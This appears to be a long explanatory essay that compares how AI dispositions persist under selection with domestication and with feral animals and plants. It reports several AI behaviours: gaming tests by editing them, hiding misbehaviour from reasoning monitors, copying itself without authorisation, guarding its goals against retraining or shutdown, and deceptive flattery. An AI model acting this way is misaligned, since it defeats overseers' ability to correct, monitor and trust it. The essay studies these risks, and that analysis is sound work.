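A system that understood its situation could work out what its developers select for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich accept this but point out that such a system would already have to be selfish, so the scenario cannot explain how selfishness evolves. A Darwinian explanation would require deceit to build up over many generations without developers ever selecting against it effectively. This is a good answer to Hendrycks's account of where selfishness comes from, but it offers little reassurance about deception itself, because selfish aims could also arise by accident in training, as Christiano fears.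 Boudry and Friederich leave such routes to catastrophe aside.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if people lost control of AI reproduction. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing power and money over many generations, they would expect the systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off. Human error could release such systems, or someone might set up such a competition on purpose. Domingos imagines an army that walls off a huge area and lets millions of robots fight for control of the factory that builds them.

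Domestication could also end without any such contest. If AI systems designed their own successors, Boudry and Friederich would expect them to do it with foresight, so the selection would not be blind. But people would no longer be doing the selecting. A disposition that had lasted only because developers selected for it would then depend on whether the designing systems did the same.

### Competition that made technology safer

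Boudry and Friederich give two examples of industries that became safer while companies or states competed. One is aviation, where airlines compete for passengers who want to arrive safely. Airlines publish their safety records and investigate accidents thoroughly, because a failure can ruin them. In 1988 a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, Scotland, and the attack revealed serious failures in the airline's security. The legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Advances in physics and engineering also made flying safer, as did national and international regulation.

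The other example is nuclear power, which became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents. Early critics had predicted that energy companies would compete to build cheap reactors quickly and neglect safety. Some analysts now think the industry's safety rules are excessive and have held it back.

The two cases show that competition does not always erode safety, but they are weaker evidence that it usually improves safety. Boudry and Friederich say it does so only when the pressure comes from factors such as customers who want safety, strict regulation and liability law. Airline passengers have an unusually strong interest in safety because they are on the plane, whereas someone who buys an AI agent that quietly breaks the law may profit from the offence while others bear the harm. Nuclear power is the weaker case for markets because many reactors belong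 to state companies or to utilities that face little competition, so its record mostly shows what strict regulators can achieve.

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than these industries. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant. AI has so many uses that regulators could hardly list every danger in advance. Engineers also understand reactors and aircraft much better than they understand neural networks, whose abilities often surprise the people who trained them.

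Boudry and Friederich doubt that either difference would favour selfish systems. A widely used system has to satisfy many testers and regulators with different demands, and breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. But that ignorance also led to nasty surprises. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous, apparently because a dormant gene became active again. A developer who selects for coding ability could similarly end up with a less honest model unintentionally.

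### One breeder or thousands

Müller and colleagues criticised this picture as too reassuring in their April 2026 paper. Boudry answered their objections at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet*, and later condensed the essay into the letter to *PNAS*. The two sides agree on the basic distinction, since Boudry equates Müller and colleagues' breeder scenario with domestication and their ecosystem scenario with going feral.

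Müller and colleagues believe that selecting for intelligence makes domestication harder. Boudry disagrees, replying that chess programs have far surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. His example shows that skill need not bring a wish to escape. It is less reassuring about systems that write software and plan their own work, because these skills would help a system escape if it had acquired that wish in some other way. A harmful system might not need to be intelligent. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects.

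Müller and colleagues also object that nobody controls AI breeding as a whole, which makes it "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry answers that domestication has usually worked this way. Thousands of medieval farmers produced crop varieties without any central programme, often without meaning to. Boudry adds that having many breeders who want different things makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish.

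Boudry is right that selection by many people is not blind selection. It is less certain that those people favour different changes. Laufer and colleagues found that developers on Hugging Face, working separately, tended to change their models in the same direction. If most of them find refusals a nuisance, refusals will become rarer in most branches. Decentralised breeding also makes it harder to get rid of a bad variant, because a single hobbyist can keep it going.

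Müller and colleagues object that even if AI companies select for docility, social media platforms may select for engagement and attackers for offensive ability, so that "selfish" traits return at a later stage. Boudry agrees that this could do harm, but denies that it would be blind selection. He compares it to tobacco companies, which did harm by making cigarettes as addictive as possible for profit, and he sees no need to call the cigarettes selfish.

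This is a convincing account of the cause, but it also implies that human selection can still erode aligned dispositions, which is what matters most here. Human selectors made cigarettes more harmful because harm and profit went together, and they could make AI models less honest for the same reason. A model that flatters a user into a bad decision harms that user even if the model is domesticated.

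### What breeders can see

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that as AI systems become more complex, the people selecting them will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. In *What Does AI Want*, Boudry grants that this carries some risk, but answers that breeders have nearly always worked this way. Until recently, they chose dogs by looks and behaviour without knowing anything about the underlying genetics.

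The comparison with dogs leaves out scale, because a rare fault in one dog affects only that dog, while every copy of a model has the same fault. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a million requests. A developer who tries 10,000 requests has only about a 1% chance of seeing it. If the public then sends ten million requests a day, it will happen about ten times a day.

Selecting on outward behaviour can also teach a system to hide its misbehaviour. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites work by Baker and colleagues, who penalised AI models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models went on misbehaving and concealed it. Dogs have little capacity for such concealment, so the history of breeding offers little guidance on how to prevent it.

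Müller and colleagues say that AI systems already deceive people, even after ordinary safety training. Boudry attributes most of the evidence to models' ability to continue stories. A model trained on human writing will play a rogue AI if someone sets up a story about one, just as it will declare love in a romance. A Darwinian explanation would require deceptive models to outcompete honest ones over many generations. Boudry thinks the opposite is happening, because companies retrain models that deceive.

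In their reply, Müller and colleagues say it matters little whether deception evolved or came from training, because either way it gives a system leverage over people. That leverage could help the system gain further abilities, including the ability to copy itself. Boudry responds that real deception needs a "locus of interest", something that stands to gain. A moth doesn't know that its wings mimic something else, but the genes for the pattern become more common when the mimicry works. According to Boudry, a deployed language model has no such stake, because its future spread does not depend on whether it fools anyone.

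That last claim is too strong. Suppose one version of a coding assistant admits when it has failed, while another convincingly reports success even when it has failed. If buyers prefer the second and the company builds next year's model on it, false reports have helped that lineage spread. Human choice then supplies the feedback that Boudry says is missing, even though the model has no desires. Boudry has a stronger case for denying that deceptive answers reveal a hidden wish to survive.

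### How near feral AI is

Müller and colleagues think that some current methods are gradually moving towards the ecosystem scenario. Their most advanced example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program in which AI agents rewrite their own code and the more successful ones produce further variants. Boudry points out that these agents succeed by scoring well on coding tests that people chose. Boudry contrasts the program with Tierra, a digital environment in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites and parasites of parasites evolved in Tierra without anyone selecting for them, but only inside a closed system.

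Müller and colleagues reply that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation in experiments. They accept that this ability did not evolve, but say it permits a transition to uncontrolled evolution. Copying alone would not be enough for that transition, because the copies would also have to vary and pass on their differences.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest a way to measure how close an AI system is to becoming feral. They would check whether the system can create new instances of itself, whether its memories or tools persist from one instance to the next, whether these can change, whether anything selects among the variants, and whether the system has access to outside computers or services. The Darwin Gödel Machine has variation, inheritance and selection, but people set up the process and choose the tests. Checking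 for these properties would be more useful than arguing over whether feral AI is "near", since a small change in how people deploy a system could add a missing one.

Boudry's case allows for the arrival of feral AI. Boudry finds it plausible that someone will eventually release self-copying systems, by accident or on purpose, and expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a true catastrophe. Parasites likewise rarely wipe out their hosts. Boudry acknowledges that humans are one important exception, since they drove several large animals to extinction by being so much cleverer, but answers that feral AI would face domesticated AI as well as people. This defence needs domesticated systems that are both capable and reliably on their owners' side, so it matters even more that their dispositions last.

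The two sides also disagree about how much caution the uncertainty justifies. Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment", after the city where COVID-19 was first detected. Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in the wild, which no AI system has. Müller and colleagues reply that their comparison was about regulation, because people knew how new animal diseases could reach humans and could have regulated more strictly. They cite the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

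Boudry replies that this principle often ignores the harm of doing without a technology. Opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution, and several countries suspended a COVID vaccine over blood clots even though the disease caused far more of them. These warnings are fair, but the Rio wording asks for cost-effective measures, which leaves room for weighing such harm. Müller and colleagues go further than Rio, saying that the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Their position and Boudry's differ little in practice, because Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

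### When the chooser wants something else

Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, reaches a similar position from how training works. Evolution tests whole organisms, and one that fails to preserve itself passes nothing on. Training adjusts a network's weights to improve its performance on tasks, and the network's own survival is not part of the score. Even a poor intermediate version contributes, because the next adjustment starts from it. Drexler therefore expects AI systems to respond to requests by default, without pursuing aims of their own. They may imitate the ambitious people in their training text, and Drexler accepts that some kinds of training or economic pressure could produce more persistent drives.

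Drexler also compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, but warns that systems selected to please people may become very good at giving them what they appear to want. Social media algorithms that maximise engagement have caused addiction and polarisation while doing what their makers selected them to do.

The domestication argument has a gap. Boudry and Friederich doubt that selfish systems would have an advantage as long as people select by criteria unrelated or opposed to those of blind selection. Unrelated criteria may not favour selfishness, but they don't maintain honesty either. If buyers care only about price and speed, they no longer select for honesty, and it will decline if it makes a system slower. In the formula for the odds of a disposition, *a* is zero when the selector is indifferent to the disposition and negative when the selector dislikes it. People therefore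 protect a disposition only if they favour it strongly enough to outweigh any disadvantage it brings.

The mathematical model in Lo and Zhao's paper on coevolution supports this conclusion. Some AI systems in the model use resources to help people, while others use all of theirs to copy themselves. If the help makes people in general better off, and people then support all AI systems equally, the helpful systems have fewer resources left for copying themselves but receive no more support than their competitors. Selection favours helpfulness only if people reward the helpful systems in particular.

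In the model, the reward for being helpful is repair. Copies of one AI system share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can disable many of them. If people restore helpful systems first, helpfulness works as insurance against such faults. This protection fails if people cannot distinguish helpful systems from the rest well enough, or if the systems learn to restore themselves. Careful checking also takes effort and benefits everyone, so people may leave it to others until too few are doing it. The model is simplified, but real buyers are also tempted to leave the testing to others.

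A simple case shows how much accuracy matters. Suppose customers renew an honest system 70% of the time and a dishonest one 50% of the time, because they often can't tell which is which. If a renewal is worth *B* to the company and honesty costs it *C*, honesty pays only if

0.7*B* − *C* > 0.5*B*

so a renewal has to be worth more than five times what honesty costs. If customers could always tell and renewed only honest systems, it would merely have to be worth more than the cost. The condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of people's choices in place of kinship. People can therefore make it worthwhile for an unrelated system to serve them, provided that they can recognise good service.

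More effort does not help if people select for the wrong thing. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) considers AI agents that generate variants of themselves and keep the one that an evaluator scores highest. Suppose it is best to take some action in 90% of cases, but the evaluator gives the highest score for 70%. The agents' scores keep improving as they settle at 70%, and generating more variants gets them there sooner. Something like this happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where one agent achieved a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test relied on. People had chosen the test, but the process still kept behaviour they did not want.

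People may not have to reward good conduct constantly to preserve it. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models agents that choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. In this model, a lineage in which every copy puts the task first dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule instead. A rare but ruinous penalty could therefore preserve some rule-following. The risk of another disaster like the Lockerbie bombing similarly keeps airlines careful, but few AI companies have faced a penalty on that scale.

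Successive versions of real models also provide evidence. In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026) tested 44 versions from six families, including Claude, GPT and Gemini, released between March 2025 and October 2026. Each version attempted 20 small programming tasks under three conditions, two of which put it under pressure, for instance by threatening to replace it if it failed. Every task had five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the written instructions, so honest code could pass only four. The models cheated in 64% of attempts, either by changing the test file or by writing code that passed the faulty test. A buyer who looked only at the number of tests passed would have preferred the models that cheated.

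Even so, later versions cheated less. The odds of cheating fell by 71% for each year between release dates. At that rate, a model family that cheated 80% of the time would cheat about 54% of the time a year later. In several families, a new version cheated far less than its predecessor, though another family cheated at high rates in every version. Differences between versions explained 44% of the variation in cheating, compared with 5% for the task and the pressure combined.

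Ozer and colleagues could not observe how developers trained the models, so they cannot say why most families improved. Developers report training against this kind of cheating, which would fit Boudry's view that they select against bad behaviour when they notice it. But people chose every version in all six families, so the fact that people were choosing cannot explain why one family did not improve.

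## The case that a disposition can preserve itself

Hendrycks expects competition to decide which dispositions last, and Boudry and Friederich expect human breeders to decide. In both views, the selector is outside the AI system. On a third view, a capable agent could in effect do the selecting itself, keeping its values by making sure that its later versions shared them.

Researchers developed this view mostly for systems that plan far ahead and can rewrite their own software. Part of the argument already applies to ordinary models, though, because developers can copy them exactly.

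### Why an agent would guard its goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something counteracts them. One is to protect their utility function, a rule that scores each possible outcome by how desirable it is.

An agent that considers changing its goals has to judge the change by the goals it has now. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books and an arsonist who suggests that it burn them instead. A future spent burning books is terrible by the agent's current goals, so it has a strong reason to refuse. According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot would resist even a smaller change, such as being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

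Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that keeping its current final goals would be useful to an agent with almost any such goals, and calls this goal-content integrity. For software, Bostrom considers it in a sense more fundamental than survival. If a program can copy itself, the survival of one particular copy matters little as long as some copy pursues the same goals.

The argument covers only final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. Bostrom notes that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more. If training has made honesty one of a model's final goals, the model has a reason to keep answering customers honestly. But a model that is honest only because honest answers have earned good ratings has a reason to start flattering people as soon as flattery earns better ones. Testers who looked only at behaviour might not be able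 to tell the two models apart until the ratings changed.

The argument also requires a system that has goals about the future and acts on them. Drexler doubts that trained models have such goals by default, and a model can have a habit of refusing without aiming to keep refusing. Still, some models have acted to keep their trained values when told they would be retrained.

### When an agent would trade its goals away

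Omohundro and Bostrom both describe exceptions. An agent might have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that cares about others. It might also delete part of its utility function if that part takes up a lot of memory and will probably never affect a decision. These cases look rare. Under competition, the important exception is that an agent may gain by changing its goals if doing so changes how others treat it.

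In an example that Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, an agent gives itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge is costly, and shows this desire to its opponents so that they won't attack. In Bostrom's example, potential partners may refuse to deal with an agent they don't trust, so the agent could make keeping its promises a final goal and let the partners verify the change.

An agent in trouble might give up much more. *Rational agents have universal drives* suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated one would rather keep some of its goals than be destroyed. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of surviving if it keeps its goals intact, and 80% if it devotes half its effort to a buyer's goals. Measured by its original goals, refusing is worth 0.1 and accepting is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the agent should accept because it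 cares about those goals.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) take this reasoning further in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality*. An agent far more powerful than everyone around it can keep its goals, because it need not worry about how others treat it. An agent with a few powerful neighbours will probably compromise on some of its goals. When many rivals are closely matched, each can gain a slight advantage by giving up a little more of what it originally wanted. Eventually the survivors could all have nearly the same goals, optimised for influencing one another. The outcome resembles Hendrycks's fitness convergence, but here agents change their goals deliberately, because each change serves the goals they have at the time.

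An agent would give up less by pretending to change its values than by changing them. Miller and colleagues therefore assume that others can see at least part of an agent's utility function. Engineers cannot yet reliably read a neural network's goals from its weights, so for now an agent gains more by appearing to have attractive values than by adopting them.

An agent that trades away its goals does not necessarily become worse for people. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI system that cares only about making paperclips. When its worried programmers consider switching it off, it rewrites itself to give their wishes equal weight, because it expects to make more paperclips that way. Competition could similarly push an agent towards honesty if its success depended on people who valued honesty and could recognise it.

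### Values that can wait

An agent does not need to give up its values if they do not put it at a disadvantage. Shulman argued in 2012 that even very demanding values might be almost no disadvantage in an extreme form of competition, a race to settle the universe. One civilisation, the Locusts, wants only to expand as fast as possible. The other, the Eudaimonians, wants to fill star systems with people who lead happy lives. The Eudaimonians can also expand at almost full speed, by waiting to create happy lives until they have reached the most distant galaxies they can. This would stop the Locusts from taking nearly everything, an outcome similar to the one Bostrom feared in 2004, in which competition removes traits people value.

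The Eudaimonians' only handicap during the race is that their probes have to carry instructions about what to do afterwards. A self-copying probe already needs an enormous amount of data for navigation and construction, and Shulman guesses that the extra instructions might add a billionth to it. The data is a small part of the probe's mass, so the instructions might slow it by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, which would matter far less than chance differences in the distances between stars.

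This works only because the race ends. Space is expanding, so only galaxies within a few billion light-years are potentially reachable, and selection has limited time to act. In an endless universe with resources in every direction, even a handicap of a trillionth would eventually be decisive. The Eudaimonians also have to be able to hold what they have settled. If attackers could easily take it, defence might use up all the resources meant for happy lives.

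In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) applies similar reasoning to competition between people and unaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its developers did not intend. The assumption is that whatever such an AI does to gain long-run influence, people with similar resources can do something analogous and gain about as much. This influence must be flexible, so that people can decide later how to use it.

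The name comes from the theory of board games. In some games, an extra move is never a disadvantage. If the second player had a winning strategy in such a game, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player cannot have a winning strategy.

Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and copy its methods. By symmetry, each group should end up with about as much influence as the AI, so people would keep 99% of the total even though their values are more complicated.

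Christiano lists many ways the assumption could fail. People cannot copy what an unaligned AI does unless they have aligned AI systems that are just as capable. People are physically fragile, so an unaligned AI could threaten to kill them, and they might have no equally serious threat to make in return. They may also care less about the distant future than the AI does, which Christiano thinks would give the AI a one-time advantage. In the comments on the post, Christiano added that some people may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

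Shulman's and Christiano's arguments are convincing for values that an agent can postpone acting on, but many aligned dispositions can't be postponed. An agent that wants a happy future can work towards it after the competition is over. But an agent that deceives customers until it dominates the market, planning to be honest afterwards, has already stopped being honest. A refusal to help make a weapon also has to come when somebody asks. In the formula for the odds of a disposition, postponement can bring the cost *c* close to zero for a goal about the future, but it doesn't lower *c* for dispositions about how to act now.

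Commercial competition also has no endpoint after which companies can stop competing and pursue what they value. While the competition lasts, an agent that has postponed its good aims may behave exactly like one that never had any. In that case, buyers and regulators could not select for the better one.

### Copies that do not drift

Copying errors can slowly remove a disposition even when it brings no competitive disadvantage. Living things cannot avoid such errors entirely, and a human child typically has dozens of new mutations. Computers can copy a file of any length without a single change, so heredity could be far more reliable in AI than in biology.

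In *AGI and Lock-in* (October 2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would allow an institution to preserve detailed values and competently pursue them for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. AGI is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work that people can.

Institutions have always had trouble preserving their founding values. The founders of a state can write a constitution, but they die, and later judges have to guess what the founders would have thought about cases they never imagined. An institution with AGI could store a whole mind that understands and shares its founding values. Whenever a new question came up, the institution could start a fresh copy and ask it.

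The stored mind must not change, and error correction can ensure this. The simplest method is to keep several copies, compare them regularly and correct each bit, or binary digit, to whatever most copies have. Suppose that each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between two checks. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two copies of the same bit have flipped, which has a probability of about

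3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

With five copies, at least three have to flip, and the probability falls to about 10⁻¹⁷. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits.

| Copies kept | Expected wrong bits after one check |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 million |
| 3 | 48 |
| 5 | 0.00016 |

Five copies would therefore let through about one wrong bit in every 6,000 checks, and a few more copies would make errors even rarer. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A single fire could destroy all the copies if they were kept in one place, so Finnveden and colleagues also recommend storing them in different places.

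To last, an institution also has to adopt better AI systems as technology improves. Copies of the original mind could examine each proposed successor and approve only those that shared the original's values. If a system's values changed while it was in use, the institution could replace it with a fresh copy. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could interrupt an institution this stable.

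Selection still occurs in this arrangement, but a stored version of the lineage does it, much as a breeder compares puppies with a written breed standard. An unchanging selector could be far more dependable than buyers or governments. But it can select only if it influences which successors people build and run. Developers currently make that decision, and they can keep a perfect copy of an old model while ignoring how it would rate the new one.

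### What exact copying does not protect

A company could keep perfect copies of its most cautious model and still lose its customers to a rival whose model sells better. Finnveden and colleagues can largely set this problem aside when they consider an institution so dominant that no rival could displace it. Their argument is strongest where competition has already ended, so it gives little reason to think a cautious model would keep its customers in a crowded market.

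A model that never changes also cannot learn. AI agents become more useful if they remember what they have done or continue training on their experience, but either could change how they behave. Error correction could protect values stored in a separate file while the rest of the system learned, but a language model's dispositions are spread across the same weights as its knowledge. Later fine-tuning can therefore change both, and researchers have measured how much of an aligned disposition it removes.

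Developers could periodically reset a model to the original, but it would lose what it had learned. They could instead have unchanged copies inspect the ones that have learned, which takes time and computing power. Finnveden and colleagues mention the extreme option of preventing all reasoning that could plausibly change a system's values, but this would halt progress in philosophy. A rival that let its systems learn freely would avoid all these drawbacks. Preserving a disposition by exact copying can therefore create a competitive disadvantage even when the disposition itself does not, depending on how much buyers value learning.

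Perhaps the most serious objection is that an agent can guard bad values as well as good ones. If training gives an agent a slightly mistaken goal, the agent has the same reason to resist repair as to resist sabotage. Omohundro warns that an intelligent system will treat any barrier to its goals as a problem to solve, and expects even a chess robot to resist being switched off unless its designers are very careful. Developers would have to get an agent's values right before it became able to defend them.

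Goal-guarding also conflicts with accepting correction, which AI researchers call corrigibility. An agent that firmly guards its honesty has a reason to resist any retraining that might weaken it. But the more completely an agent accepts correction, the more its other dispositions depend on whoever corrects it, and one that accepts all retraining will become dishonest if its owner wants that.

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, argued in an exchange with Christiano that corrigibility may also be a disadvantage in competition. An AI that respects its user's immediate wishes also has to respect the user's mistakes, so it will do worse than one that pursues the user's real interests with all its skill. Unaligned systems could exploit those mistakes, and their strategies might be too subtle for people to understand and therefore to copy.

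Christiano replied that the relevant wishes are broader than an instruction to start a car company. They are closer to a request to earn money and leave the user in charge of the company that earns it. He also meant the wishes a person would have on reflection. Dai objected that an AI following such wishes might resist someone trying to switch it off, if it judged that the person would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano's reply makes corrigibility easier to combine with competitive success, but it relies on the AI's judgement of what people want. If that judgement is wrong, people may not be able to correct it.

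The three views differ on four factual questions. The first is whether removing the selector undoes a disposition. If it doesn't, dispositions may need less protection than either Hendrycks or Boudry and Friederich suppose. The second is whether later training removes the disposition. If a little fine-tuning is enough, models are not preserving their dispositions, and exact copying preserves only the versions that nobody retrains. The third is whether the disposition reduces sales. Hendrycks's argument is weak for a disposition that buyers like or don't notice. The fourth is whether the selectors keep acting. If developers, buyers and governments keep selecting, even a disposition that loses some sales and cannot preserve itself may last.

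## What returns and what stays in feral animals and plants

Domestic animals and plants that went back to the wild provide the longest-running evidence on whether a trait disappears once its selector is removed. Some have lost domestic traits within decades, while others have kept them for thousands of years. A few domestic traits have become more common since people stopped breeding for them.

### The belief that feral animals revert

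Many early naturalists believed that domestic animals released into the wild always return to the form of their wild ancestors. Some used this as an argument against evolution. They reasoned that if breeds lose their special features as soon as people stop managing them, a species can vary only within fixed limits.

Alfred Russel Wallace, who conceived of natural selection independently of Darwin, answered them in his 1858 essay *On the Tendency of Varieties to Depart Indefinitely from the Original Type*. He accepted that domestic animals revert but gave a different reason. A pig bred to fatten quickly survives only because people feed and protect it. In the wild its descendants need speed, stamina and keen senses, so they must either recover something like the ancestral form or die out. Wild varieties have never depended on people, so we can't infer from released pigs how far wild species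 can change. Wallace's explanation also implies that a domestic trait should last if it does no harm in the wild.

Darwin doubted that feral animals reliably revert to their ancestors' wild form. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), he wrote that he had looked in vain for decisive facts behind the claim. He pointed out that many breeds could not survive in the wild, and that for others nobody knew the wild ancestor well enough to recognise a return to it. A fair test would also require releasing only one variety, because different breeds would interbreed and confuse the result.

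Darwin later described a case that did not fit the belief. In the fifteenth century, rabbits descended from one pregnant female forced settlers to abandon the island of Porto Santo, near Madeira, according to Alves, Carneiro and colleagues in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (2022). Four centuries later, Darwin found these rabbits much smaller than wild English ones and differently coloured. He thought most naturalists would have called them a separate species if they had not known the history. But some of the difference was not hereditary. One rabbit that came to London without the usual dark fur on its ears and tail had grown it within four years. Such changes within a lifetime, which biologists call plasticity, can look like evolution if nobody follows individual animals.

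Modern evidence mostly supports Darwin. Gering and colleagues conclude in their review of feral organisms that feralisation, the process of becoming feral, is not simply domestication in reverse. One reason is that feral populations rarely return to the conditions their ancestors left. Rabbits evolved in Spain, Portugal and southern France, but those in Australia face a different climate and different predators. Even if natural selection removed every trait that was harmful in Australia, the rabbits there might still differ from wild rabbits in Spain.

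### Misleading comparisons

Researchers can measure reversion only if they know what a population was like when it escaped, and they usually don't. Gering and colleagues warn that many researchers have compared feral animals with domestic ones that were not their ancestors. Suppose settlers released small pigs in 1850 and a biologist compares their descendants with the large pigs on farms today. The feral pigs will seem to have shrunk, even if they have stayed the same size and breeders have made farm pigs bigger.

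The wild population used for comparison can also be misidentified. Biologists long regarded Przewalski's horse, from the steppes of Central Asia, as the last truly wild horse. Gering and colleagues cite ancient DNA evidence that it descends from horses that the Botai people domesticated more than 5,000 years ago. If so, comparisons of feral horses with Przewalski's horse were comparisons between two feral populations.

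A feral population can also regain an ancestral trait by mating with wild relatives, in which case the trait's return shows little about what domestic animals could have recovered on their own. Gering and colleagues report that, among 23 crops that have given rise to weeds, about half of the weeds descend from a single domestic lineage and half from crosses between crops or with wild plants. *Genomic regions under selection in the feralization of the dingoes* calls the lack of isolation a major obstacle to studying the genetics of feral animals.

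*Historic samples reveal loss of wild genotype through domestic chicken introgression* reports that domestic genes have increasingly entered populations of red junglefowl, the wild ancestor of the chicken. This has made today's junglefowl more like domestic chickens, so a feral chicken compared with them may seem to have reverted further than it has.

### Brains that stay small

Domestic mammals usually have smaller brains for their body size than their wild ancestors. Breeders selected for docility, and farm animals have less need to find food or avoid predators. Brains use a lot of energy, so selection could favour a smaller one where a large one brings little benefit. If a large brain is useful again in the wild, feral animals should regain it.

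Most feral animals have not regained the brain size of their wild ancestors. In *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation*, Cucchi, Neaux and colleagues (2024) review earlier work in which feral pigs that had lived on the Galápagos Islands for about a century had brains about 30% smaller, relative to body size, than those of wild boar. Time alone does not seem to restore brain size, since sheep on Mediterranean islands still have small brains after thousands of years.

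Cucchi and colleagues also measured the brain cavities of 92 adult skulls, 18 of them from feral pigs in northern Australia. The feral pigs' brains were 14% smaller than those of wild boar, although the researchers had expected about 200 years in a large and difficult country to favour bigger brains. They conclude that the brains shrank after the pigs' release, perhaps because frequent drought and hunger made a small brain an advantage. The measurements do not establish this shrinkage, because the difference between feral and domestic pigs was not statistically significant. The 18% difference between wild boar and European domestic pigs was not significant either, so larger samples could change these results. The exact ancestors of the Australian pigs are also uncertain.

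Dingoes, which descend from domestic dogs and have lived in the wild for roughly 3,000 to 8,600 years, are an exception. According to Gering and colleagues, their brains are larger than those of domestic dogs of similar size, although the variation among dog breeds makes the comparison difficult. A long time in the wild may have affected dingoes and island sheep differently because dingoes have to hunt, while the sheep mostly graze. Feral pigs in Sardinia also have large brains, with densely packed nerve cells in the parts that process smell. But they lack some of the proteins that give wild boar their excellent sense of smell, so the return of brain size has not fully restored this ability.

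The fastest reported recovery is in American mink. Fur farmers have bred them since the 1920s, and feral mink were living in Poland by the end of the 1970s. In *Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral*, Pohle, Zalewski and colleagues (2023) compared 292 skulls from wild mink in North America and from farm and feral mink in Poland. To allow for body size, they divided each braincase's volume by the cube of the skull's length. On this measure, male farm mink had braincases 23% smaller than those of wild males, and the difference in females was 29%. Feral mink had braincases only 7% to 8% smaller than those of wild mink, after fewer than 50 years and about 40 generations.

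In the uncorrected measurements, skulls of farm males were 73.9 mm long and those of feral males 68.8 mm, but braincase volume differed by only about 0.2%. Dividing almost the same volume by the cube of a shorter length gives a figure more than a fifth larger for the feral males. In females, the feral braincase was about 3% smaller than the farm one. As Pohle and colleagues acknowledge, the bodies of feral mink shrank while their brains stayed nearly the same size.

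This makes the mink a good example of reversion in body size, which fur farmers had increased to get larger pelts, but weak evidence that a brain can recover what it lost in domestication. Feral mink may still benefit from a larger brain relative to their body size, but nobody has yet compared the brains themselves or tested whether feral mink solve problems better than farm mink. Farm food may also make individual mink grow larger, in which case part of the size difference is plasticity.

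### What rabbits lost and kept

Coat colour in rabbits fits Wallace's explanation better. Andrade and colleagues (2024), in *Selection against domestication alleles in introduced rabbit populations*, sequenced the genomes of 297 rabbits from three continents. They found that natural selection had tended to remove alleles (versions of a gene) that had become common during domestication. Alleles with drastic effects were missing, but some with milder effects were still fairly common.

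According to Uppsala University's *From pets to pests* (2024), feral rabbit populations typically contain no albino or completely black animals, even though both colours are very common in domestic rabbits. Predators can easily see rabbits of these colours. An allele that only makes the coat paler persists because it hardly affects camouflage. The feral rabbits' genomes also show signs of strong selection on genes that affect behaviour and the nervous system.

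Even a very harmful allele can take a long time to disappear. Albinism in rabbits is recessive, meaning that only animals with two copies of the allele are white. If the allele makes up 10% of all copies of the gene, and rabbits mate at random, about 1% of them are albino while another 18% carry it without showing it. Suppose predators kill every albino before it can breed. If *q*₀ is the allele's frequency at the start and *q*ₜ its frequency after *t* generations, then

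1/*q*ₜ = 1/*q*₀ + *t*

The fall from 10% to 1% takes 90 generations, and the fall from 1% to 0.1% takes another 900. The simpler formula for the odds of a disposition predicts a much faster decline because it leaves out hidden carriers. A trait can thus become very rare in a feral population long before the population loses the ability to produce it. If people captured the animals and bred for white coats again, they might not need a new mutation.

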